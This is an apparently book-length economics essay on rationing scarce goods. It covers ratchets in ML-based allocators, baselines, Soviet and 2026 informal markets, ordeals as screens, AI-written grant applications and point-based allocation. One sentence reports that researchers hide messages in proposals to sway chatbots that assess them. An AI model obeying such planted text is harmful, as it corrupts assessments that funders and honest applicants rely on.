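An allocator that uses machine learning can create a ratchet even if nobody writes a rule about past use. Suppose an agency trains a model to predict how many hours of home care each person will need next month. Last month's hours will probably be among the best predictors, so the model will give them a large weight, say 0.6. A claimant who uses one hour less this month gets 0.6 hours less next month. Even if the claimant uses every allotted hour from then on, the allotment is 0.36 hours lower the month after, then 0.22, and so on. A claimant who leaves one unneeded hour unused therefore loses 1.5 hours in total, and anyone who works this out has a reason to use the hour.

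Once claimants use everything they get, each month's use equals that month's allotment, which the agency calculated from the previous month's use. Past use then looks like an almost perfect predictor, so the next version of the model gives it even more weight. At a weight of 0.9, a claimant who handed back one hour would lose a total of nine hours over the following months. The agency's measured error falls with each round of retraining, even though its data contain less and less information about need. Some allocators retrain their models to keep up with gaming, but here retraining would strengthen the incentive to game.

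One person has almost no effect on the weights of a model trained on 100,000 people, so individuals mainly need to protect their own records. A chain of care homes that supplies a third of the data may also have reason to consider how its records will affect the next formula.

The agency could drop past use from the model, but it would lose useful information, since many people use more care because they are sicker. Other data may also stand in for past use, such as the number of carers assigned to a person, which depends on how many hours that person used before.

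### What the remedies cost in accuracy

The allocator can adjust more slowly by reducing λ. The table uses Weitzman's formula with 10% interest, and also shows how much of a permanent change in a claimant's need the allocator has taken into account after one and five years.

| Share of the gap added each year (λ) | Share of the bonus that the claimant keeps | Real change reflected after 1 year | After 5 years |
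|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 50% | 97% |
| 0.25 | 29% | 25% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 10% | 41% |

Slow adjustment suits a factory better than a patient whose illness is getting worse. A cap on the size of each adjustment does less to remove the incentive to inflate use. If a baseline can rise by at most two units a year, a user gains as much as before by inflating it by one unit, though the cap would have limited Linde's gains. The cap also delays help for anyone whose need has risen by more than two units.

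If the planner fixes the target for five years and then raises it by half of the average excess, a producer who maintains extra output throughout the plan keeps 55% of the bonus for it, compared with 17% when the target changes every year. But a fixed target goes out of date. If a typical household's use rises or falls at random by half a unit a year, a baseline fixed in advance is off by about half a unit after one year and 1.1 units after five. Families that have grown get too little credit, and families whose children have left home get credit for doing nothing. The allocator also has to take the baseline from a period before anyone knew about the scheme, because otherwise claimants can inflate it, as Rumford did in its five days.

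Control groups remove the claimant's own past use from the calculation. The allocator picks some similar customers at random, leaves them out of the scheme and uses their consumption during the event as the baseline. Wolak used this method to measure the overpayment in Anaheim. It also avoids underestimating what honest customers save. A family that gets used to running the dishwasher late at night may do so on ordinary days too, which lowers its baseline and hides part of its savings. Todd, Cappers and colleagues, in *Spillover as a Cause of Bias in Baseline Evaluation Methods*, found that even the best past-use baselines in common use are biased, and linked the bias to this kind of spillover. Field studies in *Go for the Silver?* point to the same cause, along with differences between the people who join a scheme and those who don't.

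The drawback is that a control group provides a much more accurate baseline for a large group than for one household. If households typically differ from the average by two units, a control group of 10,000 estimates the average to within about 0.02 units, but using that average as the baseline for one household will typically give an error of two units. The allocator can pay a supplier accurately for all its customers together, but the supplier still has to decide how to divide the money among them. Customers in the control group also miss out on the payments.

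Synthetic control is a compromise between using a customer's own history and using a control group. *A Generalized Synthetic Control Method for Baseline Estimation in Demand Response Services* (2026) adapts it to electricity schemes. The basic method finds a weighted mix of other customers whose past use matches the customer's, then takes that mix's use on the day as the baseline. The baseline therefore accounts for conditions that affect everyone, such as a cold evening. But a customer who has used an extra unit every day will match a mix of slightly larger users, so the baseline can still be about a unit too high unless the matching period is long or ends before the scheme begins.

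Another option is to ask customers for their own baseline. *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* (2019) combines self-reports with a lottery. The scheme asks only some customers to cut their use at each event, and penalises the others if their use differs from what they reported. If it calls on one household in ten, overstating by one unit earns a household 0.10 on average. In the other nine cases the household has to waste a unit costing 0.20 or pay the penalty, so if the penalty is at least 0.20, overstating costs 0.18 on average. If the scheme called on one household in five, overstating would earn 0.20 and cost only 0.16, so it would be profitable however large the penalty. The scheme therefore has to recruit many more households than it calls on, and it penalises people whose evening use is hard to predict. Wang and Tang add that the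 work of reporting may put customers off joining.

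## Resale, diversion and informal exchange

A claimant who cannot get more of a scarce good from the allocator may get it from someone else. A shop assistant can keep goods back for friends, and a driver can sell fuel to a neighbour. Such exchange outside the official rule is an informal market. Goods can then end up with people the rule did not choose, even if the allocator applies the rule exactly as written.

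### Two prices for one good

Suppose a state shop receives 100 coats a month to sell at 20 each. Some people have no time to queue and would rather buy at the back door. They would buy 30 coats at 50 each, and ten fewer for each 10 added to the price. An assistant who sells a coat this way puts 20 in the till and keeps the rest, but has a one in ten chance of a fine of 300, or 30 on average. Assistants will sell at the back door until the price falls to 50, when the 30 they keep only just covers the average fine. That leaves 70 coats for the queue.

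If the state raises the fine to 400, the risk costs an assistant 40 a coat. The back-door price rises to 60 and sales fall to 20. Stricter control therefore shrinks the trade but makes each remaining sale more expensive. (The price would rise less if some back-door buyers picked up the extra coats at the counter.)

The higher fine raises the premium from 30 a coat to 40, because the premium has to cover the risk that an ordinary assistant runs. An assistant whose cousin is the inspector runs no risk and keeps the whole premium as profit. Anyone who can offer such protection can also charge more for it.

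### The Soviet second economy

The Soviet Union left a long record of informal markets, though none involved AI. In 1977 the economist Gregory Grossman defined the "second economy" as all production and exchange that people carried out directly for private gain or knew to be illegal. Gaddy (1991), in *The Labor Market and the Second Economy in the Soviet Union*, called this the standard definition. It is broad enough to include legal trade, such as selling home-grown vegetables at a farmers' market.

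Part of the second economy consisted of goods that staff or thieves took from the state. *The Black Market and Shortages In State Stores* (Dorofeev, 1981), a newspaper investigation in Krasnodar, a city of more than 500,000 people, traced the lack of basic toiletries and cosmetics in the shops to widespread theft, which stocked a black market that operated in broad daylight. This suggested that the black market was causing shortages, whereas Soviet commentators usually blamed shortages for black markets.

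Workers also took time from their jobs. Gaddy compared the official and actual working hours of 782 married men, using a survey of Soviet emigrants to the United States run by researchers at Berkeley and Duke. Most officially worked about 40 hours a week, but between 30 and 40 once Gaddy subtracted the time they spent in shop queues or on private jobs. Workers seemed to treat what they could take from the job as equivalent to wages, so a crackdown on pilfering would have felt like a pay cut. They also put more hours into private work when it paid better.

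Enterprises also traded informally. A factory that needed a part but had no allocation order for it could send a fixer, known as a *tolkach* or "pusher". The encyclopedia entry *Blat* says the supplier could declare good output to be "rejects", which it could legally sell without an order. The factory got the part in time to meet its plan, and the supplier's records showed defects that had never occurred.

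Alena Ledeneva of University College London, in a piece published by Montrose Associates (2007), defines the Russian word *blat* as using personal networks to obtain scarce goods and get around formal procedures. A butcher might keep meat for a doctor who had found a hospital bed for the butcher's mother. No money changed hands, and the return favour might come years later, so inspectors had little to find. In Baltic Worlds' *Economies of Favors or Corrupt Societies*, Ledeneva describes the result as empty shops and full fridges, but stresses that there was always a limit to what friends could do.

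Shortage probably explains more of blat than Russian culture does. Ledeneva (2008), in *Blat and Guanxi*, compared blat with the Chinese practice of *guanxi* and found that similar pressures from the shortage economy had produced both. She also argues that blat lost its central role after the Soviet Union ended.

People also got around the official rules for housing, which cannot be hidden the way shop goods can. Alexeev (1988), in *Market vs. Rationing*, used emigrants' survey answers to show that market forces had partly replaced the administrative rationing of Soviet city flats.

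### How large it was

Nobody could measure the second economy directly, because much of it was illegal. Researchers asked emigrants about their former lives, and later found the Soviet state's surveys of family budgets in the archives. *Informal economy activities of Soviet households* (Kim, 2003) uses those surveys. The income figures from emigrants come from the encyclopedia entry *Second Economy*, and Gaddy reports the other two estimates.

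| Source | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, from state budget surveys, 1969–1990 | Informal share of household spending | 23% |
| Berkeley-Duke emigrant survey | Informal share of urban household income in Russia | About 27% |
| Two other emigrant surveys | Same | About half as much |
| Vladimir Treml, from the Berkeley-Duke survey | Informal share of urban working hours, late 1970s | 11.5% |
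| Soviet economists' upper estimate, mid-1980s | Private services compared with official services | About half |

Both methods have weaknesses. People who emigrate are not typical of those who stay, and families who answered a state survey had good reason to leave out illegal purchases. The measures also differ, since Kim counts food that families grew for themselves. Official statistics already included some of this activity or its inputs, which is how 23% of household spending can add only 6.8% to Soviet national product.

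Kim found that the informal share did not increase over time, but Treml (1995), in *The Second Economy and the Destabilizing Effect of Its Growth*, argues that the illegal economy grew fast in the 1970s and 1980s. Both may be right, because a fall in home-grown food could have offset a rise in illegal trade, and Kim found that illegal production and profiteering tended to increase in the late 1980s.

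### Copied licences and cheap diesel in 2026

The fuel rationing of 2026 used QR codes and databases but no AI. In Myanmar, every station can see how much fuel a vehicle has drawn, which stops drivers from filling up at one station after another. This tracking also gives people a reason to draw fuel on a copy of someone else's registration certificate. The real owners queued and then learned that their quota was gone. A station worker in Yangon told DVB that this was happening everywhere, and that staff could not serve a vehicle whose limit showed as used, whether it was the original or the copy.

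In July the energy ministry offered victims a separate QR code. To get one, a victim needs a letter from the transport authority confirming that the certificate is genuine, copies of identity papers, and the time, date and station of the purchases that somebody else made. This leaves most of the work to the person who lost the fuel. One owner in Mandalay hinted that insiders had made the fraudulent copies, but offered no proof.

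Sri Lanka's QR quotas coincided with falls of 10% in diesel use and 9% in petrol use, and the cabinet spokesperson described these falls to Daily FT as relatively limited. The figures do not measure how much fuel drivers passed on to each other.

India's problem came from having two legal prices for diesel. Bulk buyers paid about 40 rupees a litre less at ordinary filling stations than through their usual suppliers, so a company using 2,000 litres a day could save 80,000 rupees a day by sending its vehicles to the pump. In May 2026, diesel sales at state-owned companies' stations were more than 10% above the previous year's level in 327 districts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Notifies Control Order To Curb Black Marketing, Hoarding Of Diesel* (2026). Diesel was not rationed, so these buyers were not breaking any limit, but they were using up a supply that the government had kept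 cheap for others.

In June the government issued a control order, initially for up to 90 days. Zawya's *India curbs bulk fuel buying at retail pumps, caps diesel sales* reports that it also told stations to sell no more than 200 litres a day to any customer or vehicle. The cap makes the switch less convenient, but a full allowance still saves 8,000 rupees, and the company could send ten vehicles to collect its 2,000 litres. One vehicle could also fill up at several stations if they do not share their records. Sharing records would make it worthwhile to copy another vehicle's identity, as in Myanmar.

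### Fingerprint checks in Indian ration shops

India sells subsidised food through local shops, whose dealers can claim to have served people who never came and sell the grain elsewhere. In the state of Jharkhand, the government began asking beneficiaries to prove their identity with a fingerprint. This check does not use AI to judge need.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied a fingerprint requirement for collecting grain in a large randomised experiment, then followed a second reform. The requirement alone did not reduce leakage, meaning grain that the government paid for and beneficiaries did not receive. However, it caused households that had not previously registered an ID to receive about 10% less food. Leakage fell after the government began using the shops' transaction records to decide how much grain to send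 them, but beneficiaries also received less. During the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point.

A reform can reduce both theft and the amount of food families receive. In an invented example, a shop receives 1,000 kilograms of grain a month for 100 families, who are each entitled to 10. The dealer gives each family 8 and sells the other 200 kilograms privately. A new machine records sales of 800 kilograms a month, so after three months the shop should have 600 kilograms in stock. The government therefore sends only 400 for the fourth month. Its loss falls sharply, but unless the dealer buys grain to replace the 600 kilograms already sold, each family gets 4 kilograms, half of what it received before.

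The government could avoid this by starting the count from the stock inspectors actually find in the shop, and by recovering old losses from the dealer in cash. A fingerprint proves only that a family came to the shop, so a dealer can take the print, record 10 kilograms and hand over 8. Families therefore need to know their entitlement and have somewhere to complain.

Some Indian welfare schemes now verify people with AI facial recognition. Tyagi's *AI in Welfare Systems* cites the app used in state childcare centres and warns that people lose support when the system fails to recognise them. Better matching would reduce that harm, but facial recognition is no better than fingerprinting at showing how much food a person took home.

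### Who gains from informal trade

Some economists defend informal trade, arguing that it moves goods to people who value them more. In the earlier queue for allotments, the carer who valued one at 80 went without, while someone who valued one at 40 got one and gained 5 after allowing for the official price of 20 and a three-hour wait. If that person sells the allotment to the carer for 60, the seller's gain rises from 5 to 25 and the carer gains 20 instead of nothing.

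Resale becomes a problem when people queue in order to resell. Suppose there are more carers than allotments, and plenty of people whose time is worth 5 an hour. The carers bid the resale price up to 80, which is all that an allotment is worth to them. Resellers then compete for places until the wait reaches twelve hours. By then their time in the queue is worth 60, which is their whole margin. Every allotment now goes to a carer, but neither the carers nor the resellers gain anything, so there is nothing with which to compensate the people who used to get allotments for themselves and have lost their small gains.

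Stahl and Alexeev (1985) analysed the general case in *The influence of black markets on a queue-rationed centrally planned economy*. They proved that a black market makes a queueing economy "queue-efficient", roughly meaning that the economy does as well as it can with fixed prices and queues. But they also proved that an economy with a black market is not necessarily better than one without, even if the winners compensate the losers.

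Informal trade can benefit some people on low incomes. *Rationing, Queues, and Black Markets* (Polterovich, 1993) models a country that replaces rationing or queues with an open market. A group of people on low incomes loses from the change, and loses more if a black market already existed. A likely reason is that poor people with time to spare can earn money by queueing for others.

A more serious objection is that informal trade drains the official supply. Kim and Shida (2014), in *Shortages and the Informal Economy in the Soviet Republics*, tested this in all 15 republics from 1965 to 1989. They measured shortage as household money income divided by shop stocks, and informal trade as household spending in informal markets relative to national output. When they allowed each to affect the other, they estimated that a 10% rise in shortages increases informal trade by about 1.8%, and a 10%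 rise in informal trade worsens shortages by about 4.4%. They call this a vicious circle and conclude that central planning was hard to sustain.

In their estimates, shortages and informal trade increase each other, but the effect soon fades. A 10% rise in shortages would increase informal trade enough to add about 0.8% to shortages, and the next round would add less than 0.1%. In a version of the model that includes the previous year's values, more informal trade goes with worse shortages in the same year but milder ones in the next. The shortage measure may also mislead, because informal sales can raise household income without changing what shops have in stock. The research gives more support to the claim that shortages increased informal trade than to the claim that informal trade caused the system to collapse.

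Informal trade also rewards connections. A shop manager or surgeon has more favours to offer than a pensioner living alone. But official Soviet rationing involved favouritism too. In *Commissars and cars*, Lazarev and Gregory examined archived decisions by three top officials who allocated cars and trucks. Political gift-giving explained the decisions well, but the needs of the economy did not. Where officials give scarce goods to their friends, a black market at least lets people with money but no friends in office buy those goods.

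The allocator also loses accurate information. Treml found that purchases of many goods in Russian and Ukrainian state shops responded less and less to legal incomes, which he attributes to illegal earnings and black-market purchases. A planner who predicted demand from wages would have been increasingly wrong. In Myanmar, victims' records list fuel they never received, and in India the May sales figures show demand in the districts where companies sent their trucks. An allocator that relied on these records could send next month's supply to the wrong places.

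### Tighter checks, a smaller gap or legal resale

An allocator can reduce back-door sales by making them riskier or less profitable. In the coat example, raising the fine to 500 has the same effect on these sales as raising the official price to 40, if buyers' demand does not change.

| Policy | Back-door price | Coats sold at the back door | Profit per coat for a protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
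| Price 20, fine 300 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Price 20, fine 500 | 70 | 10 | 50 |
| Price 40, fine 300 | 70 | 10 | 30 |

The higher price brings the state an extra 2,000 without making protection more valuable, but everyone in the queue pays 20 more for a coat. The state could return the money to poor households if it knows which ones are poor. India could likewise have closed its diesel gap by raising the pump price, which would have hurt ordinary motorists, or by subsidising bulk buyers, which would have cost the government money and encouraged those buyers to use more.

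The third option is to let people sell their rations legally. If the state gives 100 households one coupon each to buy a coat at 20, and a coat would sell for 50 in an open market, each coupon is worth 30. A household that would pay at most 35 for a coat gains 15 by using its coupon and 30 by selling it. Nobody needs to queue, and the households receive the coupons' total value of 3,000. If the shop must also hand in a coupon for every coat it wants replaced, an assistant who secretly sells a coat without taking a coupon has to buy one for 30, which leaves no profit.

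Sah (1987), in *Queues, Rations and Market Comparisons*, distinguishes rations that people can resell from those they cannot, and finds that the rich do better without rationing than under either kind. Poor households can gain from a resalable coupon because they can sell it even if they cannot afford the good it covers.

Legal resale has limits of its own:

- It makes each coupon worth stealing or forging, so it depends on a secure register of claimants.
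- It works badly when the allocator cares who uses the good. A parent in debt may sell a child's milk ration, and an insurer does not want a patient to sell a prescription.
- It suits rations that everyone receives automatically. Where people have to apply, as with driving tests, resale rewards whoever books fastest, and it gives claimants under the uniform rule a reason to ask for more than they need.

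Legal resale would also show the allocator how scarce the good is and which households can do without it. If the allocator used that information to cut sellers' rations the next year, it would create another ratchet effect, and households would go back to selling in secret.

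## Screening by effort, and by points that claimants spend

An allocator that cannot check how much people need a good can look at what they will give up to get it. Economists call a demand on claimants' time or effort an ordeal if the allocator imposes it so that only people who value the good enough will claim. A queue, a long form, a journey or an interview can work this way. The allocator can also give each claimant a budget of points that can be spent only on the rationed goods, so that asking for one good means giving up another.

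### The case for a tiresome form

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, imagined two people who qualify for the same benefit. One would gain 100 units of well-being from it and the other only 10. A requirement that reduces each person's well-being by 11 units deters the second from claiming and leaves the first with a net gain of 89.

Suppose a clinic has 100 places on a course of treatment. A place is worth 100 to each of 100 people in great need and 40 to each of 200 people in mild need, and the clinic cannot tell them apart. If the application form takes effort that each person counts as a loss of 50, only people in great need apply, and they get all the places.

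If an AI assistant cuts the effort of filling in the form to 5, all 300 people apply. If the clinic draws lots, someone in mild need has a one in three chance of a place worth 40, so applying is worth 13.3 on average, well above the 5 of effort. People in great need then get a third of the places on average.

The form can also fail without AI. If people in great need are so ill that completing it is a burden of 120 to them, they don't apply, and the places stay empty. If the clinic replaces the form with an interview on its premises, which is a burden of 15 for people in mild need and 120 for the very ill, everyone in mild need applies and they get every place.

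| Cost of applying | Who applies | Places for people in great need | Total benefit minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form, 50 for everyone | People in great need | 100 | 5,000 |
| Form with AI help, 5 for everyone | All 300 | 33 on average | 4,500 |
| Interview, 15 for mild need, 120 for great need | People in mild need | 0 | 1,000 |
| No cost, places drawn by lot | All 300 | 33 on average | 6,000 |

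The free draw produces the largest total because nobody wastes effort. Even the easiest form that keeps out people in mild need would require 40 in effort and only equal the draw. An ordeal does better when needs differ more. If a place were worth 10 to people in mild need instead of 40, a form requiring 10 in effort would keep them out and leave a total of 9,000, against 4,000 from the draw. An allocator that cares much more about reaching people in great need than about the total may still prefer the form in the original example.

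Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that, in general, a restriction must burden impostors much more than the intended recipients. They illustrate this with two workers, one of whom can earn twice as much per hour as the other. The state wants to help the low earner but sees only income, so the high earner could work less and claim too. The state can transfer up to 1.25 before that becomes worthwhile. If it also limits recipients' earnings to 3.6, below the 4.375 the low earner would choose, the high earner would have to give up more income to qualify, so the state can raise the transfer to 1.575. The low earner dislikes the limit but ends up better off overall.

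The result depends on who finds the ordeal harder. Deshpande and Li show in an appendix to *Who Is Screened Out?* that the same model gives the opposite answer if the burden is mental effort and falls more heavily on people with less ability. A well-paid lawyer loses more earnings by queuing than somebody without work does, but finds a form full of legal terms easier.

### Who gives up when applying gets harder

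An experiment in Indonesia supports screening claimants with a very small ordeal. In 2011 the government extended a cash programme for very poor families to new areas. The programme paid about $130 a year for up to six years and selected families with a proxy means test, which used about 30 household traits and no AI. For *Self-Targeting* (2014), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues randomly assigned 400 villages to one of two procedures. In some villages, officials interviewed families from existing lists, added others they thought were poor, and enrolled everyone who passed the test. In the others, families had to travel to a registration site and wait in line to take the same test.

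Beneficiaries in the villages with applications were poorer, consuming 21% less per person. The very poorest families were also twice as likely to get the benefit there, partly because the usual lists missed many of them. But only about 60% of the very poor applied. Alatas and colleagues estimate that, for the same budget, applications reduced the poverty gap (how far people fall below the poverty line) by 29% to 41% more than automatic screening did.

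Better-off families stayed away mainly because they expected to fail the test. Even the poorest families rarely had more than a 40% chance of passing, so an application was worth up to about $312 to them over six years. A family with a 5% chance could expect $39, and wealthier families less. Half a day of travel and queueing deterred many of these better-off families. When Alatas and colleagues randomly placed some registration sites further away, fewer people applied, but the distance discouraged poor and better-off families alike.

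The small effort of applying worked as a screen because a test followed it. If a test catches most unsuitable applicants, they have little reason to make even a small effort to apply. In the clinic example no test follows the form, so the form is the only screen.

Evidence from the United States shows that an ordeal can exclude people with good claims. The Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, has closed many of the local offices where staff helped people apply. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) compared areas that lost an office with areas that lost one several years later. Applications fell by 10%, but the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. If half of all applications normally succeed, a closure reduces 100 applications to 90 and 50 awards to 42. The ten missing applications would have produced eight awards, so the people who gave up had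 better claims than the average applicant.

After some offices closed, applications fell by 34% among people with conditions of medium severity, but by less than 5% among the mildest and the most severe cases, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. They fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school and 5% among college graduates. Crowding at the remaining offices explained 54% of the drop and extra travel only 4%, although the typical wait at neighbouring offices rose by less than five minutes. The people who gave up acted as if their time were worth $100 an hour, which suggests that they misjudged the value of the benefit or found the process harder than the time it took would imply.

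A third study, *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019), made applying easier instead. It covered 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but did not receive it. One third got no contact, one third got a letter saying that they were likely to qualify, and one third got the letter and an offer of help by phone with the application. Nine months later, 6%, 11% and 18% of the three groups, respectively, had enrolled.

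The people who enrolled because of the letter or the help were less needy than those who enrolled unaided. They received smaller benefits and had been in hospital less often. This fits Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument, since the old obstacles had held back people with less to gain. But about 70% of the people who received a letter never phoned, and they looked needier than those who did. Making applications easier helps people who are ready to apply, but it may not reach those who don't respond to a letter.

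An AI assistant that fills in forms would have much the same effect as the helpers on the phone. It would weaken a form that was screening out people with little need, but it would also remove an obstacle for the people the disability offices lost. In the clinic example, if an assistant cuts the burden of the form on the very ill from 120 to 5, their share of the places rises from zero to a third.

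### Research grants after ChatGPT

The best records of how AI affects written applications come from research funding, where scientists have always had to write long proposals. Funders want the proposals mainly for their content, but the work of writing them also discourages people with weak ideas.

Suppose 100 grants are each worth 300 days of work to whoever wins one, and a proposal takes 30 days to write. If researchers are equally likely to win, they will keep applying until the chance of success falls to 10%, which happens at 1,000 proposals. If AI cuts the writing to three days, they will keep applying until the chance falls to 1%, at 10,000 proposals. Researchers as a group spend 30,000 days on proposals in both cases, but with AI the funder has ten times as many to read.

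The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 funders in six countries grew by 17% between 2022 and 2024, and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. The increase ranged from 14% for one British fellowship to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, so the timing is consistent with AI contributing to the rise, but the institute accepts that other causes may explain some of it.

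Those causes are hard to separate at the European Research Council (ERC). Its latest call for Starting Grants, for early-career researchers, drew 7,710 proposals, 60% more than the year before. It will fund 373 of them, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026). But the ERC had begun accepting people up to ten years after their doctorate, up from seven, and its budget for the call had shrunk. Proposals for its Advanced Grants, for established researchers, rose by only 3.9% in 2026, although they were 37% higher than two years earlier, according to the ERC (2026). Established researchers can use chatbots too, so the wider eligibility probably explains much of the jump in Starting Grants. But Starting Grant proposals had already grown by 13% and then 22% in the two previous calls, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications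 surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026).

In the Netherlands, the main funder, NWO, is also getting more applications but says that AI is not yet the deciding factor. Government cuts have led more researchers to seek outside money, according to Vox magazine's *AI zorgt voor stortvloed aanvragen onderzoeksgeld, NWO gaat weer naar loting kijken* (2026). NWO asks for a short proposal first and a full one only from those who pass. This saves researchers' time, but it may also attract more applicants because a short proposal takes less work.

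AI also affects what proposals contain. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, obtained every proposal, funded or not, that researchers at two large US universities sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) over several years. They estimated from the wording how much of each abstract a language model had written, then compared proposals by the same researcher. Proposals with more AI writing were closer in subject to work that the agency had recently funded. At NIH, high AI use was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher than low use. At NSF, there was no detectable difference.

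Qian and colleagues present these as associations, since researchers may use AI on projects that were already more likely to be funded. To check whether AI merely makes everyone's prose alike, they had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewritten abstracts were no closer to funded work than the originals, so the ideas themselves seem to have converged. If AI raises the odds of funding at NIH, researchers who avoid it are at a disadvantage, much as an honest factory was when the others padded their steel orders.

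### Bans, caps and automatic reading

Some lead researchers used AI tools to submit more than 40 applications to NIH in a single round. In response, NIH (2025) announced that it would accept at most six applications per lead researcher in a calendar year, and that it would not consider a proposal substantially developed by AI to be the applicant's original idea.

The ban depends on detection, which a researcher may avoid by editing a draft carefully. The cap is easier to enforce because it needs only a count and a reliable list of names. However, NIH expects it to affect relatively few people, and it does not prevent an increase spread across many researchers. The cap would remove 34 of one researcher's 40 proposals, but if 1,000 researchers each went from sending one proposal to sending three, the funder would have 2,000 more to read, all within the cap.

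Funders can also use AI to assess applications that AI has written. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six openly available models score 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. The best model's rankings had a correlation of 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation between human reviewers was only slightly higher, at 0.24. The gap was much wider at the later panel stage, with 0.14 for the model and 0.38 between panel members. Yusuf suggests that such scores could help identify the weakest proposals early. Larger models may do better, but the low agreement between people limits how much any score can prove.

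AI rejected half of the applications to a British cybersecurity scheme before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reports that the organisers promised to look at every application again after a backlash. Vox magazine notes that some researchers try to game machine reading by hiding messages in their text to influence chatbots that assess it.

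### Costs that software cannot pay

AI makes written ordeals less effective for screening because it can produce text with little effort from the claimant. Ordeals that a claimant has to bear in person still work. An AI assistant could complete an Indonesian family's form, but somebody would still have to travel to the registration site, and officials would still check the roof. However, journeys and interviews are hardest for people who are ill, disabled or caring for someone, and they often have the greatest need.

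The good itself can also screen claimants. Nichols and Zeckhauser compare a cash grant of $5,000 with a package of $3,000 and basic housing worth $2,000. A family with an income of $6,000, including the grant, would have spent $2,000 on that kind of housing anyway, so it loses nothing. A family hiding another $9,000 of income would rather live somewhere better, so the package is worth less to it than the cash. Software cannot get around this, because the family must live in the housing. But this screening works only if poor people would choose the basic version anyway, and it can still go wrong in individual cases. The US public insurer Medicaid once covered a girl with a brain infection only while she stayed in hospital, although care at home would have been better for her and cost less. President Reagan had the requirement waived.

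Some funders rely on an applicant's record instead, since a long list of publications is harder to produce quickly. That favours people who have already won grants. Smith (2026), in *AI-Assisted Applications Strain Research Funders, Funding Forward Post Finds*, describes the opposite approach in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, where a blind first stage hides the applicant's name and institution from reviewers. This is fairer to newcomers but relies entirely on the text.

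The NIH cap suggests another way to discourage weak applications. When a researcher can send only six applications a year, a weak one uses up a place that a better idea could have had. AI makes applications easier to write, but it doesn't raise the cap.

### Points instead of money

Artificial money extends this idea. The allocator gives each claimant a budget of points that have no value outside the scheme, and claimants bid with them for the goods they want most.

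Suppose two food banks want two truckloads, one of cereal and one of potatoes. The northern food bank already gets potatoes from local farmers, so it values the cereal at 8 and the potatoes at 2. The southern one values the cereal at 5 and the potatoes at 7. If requests are free, both ask for both loads, and tossing a coin for each load gives the northern food bank 5 on average and the southern one 6. If each instead has 10 points to spend on the loads, it makes sense for the northern one to put nearly all of its points on the cereal and the southern one on the potatoes. The northern food bank then gets 8 and the southern one 7.

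Points avoid Weitzman's objection to prices, because rich claimants have no more points than poor ones unless the allocator gives them more. They also avoid the waste of an ordeal, since spent points move to someone else, while the effort of filling in a form helps nobody.

### How American food banks bid for donations

In 2005, Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks, introduced a system in which the food banks spend points on food. It uses no AI. The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped design it, describes it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). Before 2005, headquarters offered each load to the next food bank in a queue, which could accept or refuse it. Headquarters knew roughly how many poor people each food bank served, but not what each already had in stock, which depends heavily on local donors.

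Feeding America now gives each food bank an account in a currency called shares, with more shares for those that serve more poor people. Food banks bid for truckloads in sealed auctions each working day, and the highest bidder gets the load and pays its bid. Feeding America then redistributes the spent shares to all food banks according to need. Food banks can save shares and sell food they cannot use to other food banks, and small ones can borrow shares. Bids can be negative, so a food bank can earn shares by taking a load that nobody wants.

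Food banks with generous local donors saved their shares for scarce items such as cereal, while others bought large amounts of cheaper food. In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), Prendergast estimated that this sorting raised the value of the food by 21%, or about $115 million a year. Small food banks obtained 72% more food per client, by weight, than large ones, with little loss of nutritional quality.

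The estimate has no comparison group that stayed in the old queue, because all the food banks changed systems together. It also treats bids as a good measure of what the food was worth. Unlike most allocators, Feeding America had bidders who were professional staff, dealt with the system daily and broadly shared its aims. A household that claims a benefit once a year would have far less practice.

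### Sharing one scanner for years

Later research covers claimants who compete repeatedly for the same resource. Suppose ten clinics share a scanner for 1,000 days, and each has 100 urgent days scattered at random. If a clinic can enter a daily draw for the scanner just by declaring the day urgent, every clinic will declare every day urgent. Each clinic will then get the scanner on about 10 of its 100 urgent days.

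In another version of the scanner example, each clinic gets 100 points for the whole period and bids for the scanner in a daily auction. Artur Gorokh, Siddhartha Banerjee and Krishnamurthy Iyer showed in *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market* (2021) that a claimant in such a scheme can secure about half of what it would ideally get, however the others behave. A clinic can do this by bidding 2 points on each urgent day until it runs out. The other nine clinics have 900 points between them and must spend more than 2 to outbid it, so they can block it on fewer than 450 days. If they cannot predict its urgent days, they will block about 45 of them at most. That leaves at least about 55 urgent days, and the clinic has enough points to win 50 of them.

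This is the minimum a clinic would get if its rivals set out to harm it. Clinics that bid for their own benefit would usually leave one another more. But the approach relies on clinics having a similar number of urgent days. A clinic that serves an older population would need a larger budget, and the allocator would have to set it by some measure of need, which clinics could then game.

### Hoarded points, collusion and bad bids

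Claimants can hoard points as they hoard goods. Joan and Richard Sweeney described a small case in *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis* (1977). About 150 couples in Washington, DC, paid one another for babysitting in paper coupons. Many wanted to build up a reserve, so they stayed in and offered to babysit. Since few couples were going out, there was little babysitting to do, and couples became even more reluctant to spend their coupons. The co-op recovered after it issued more coupons, but it later issued too many and ran short of sitters.

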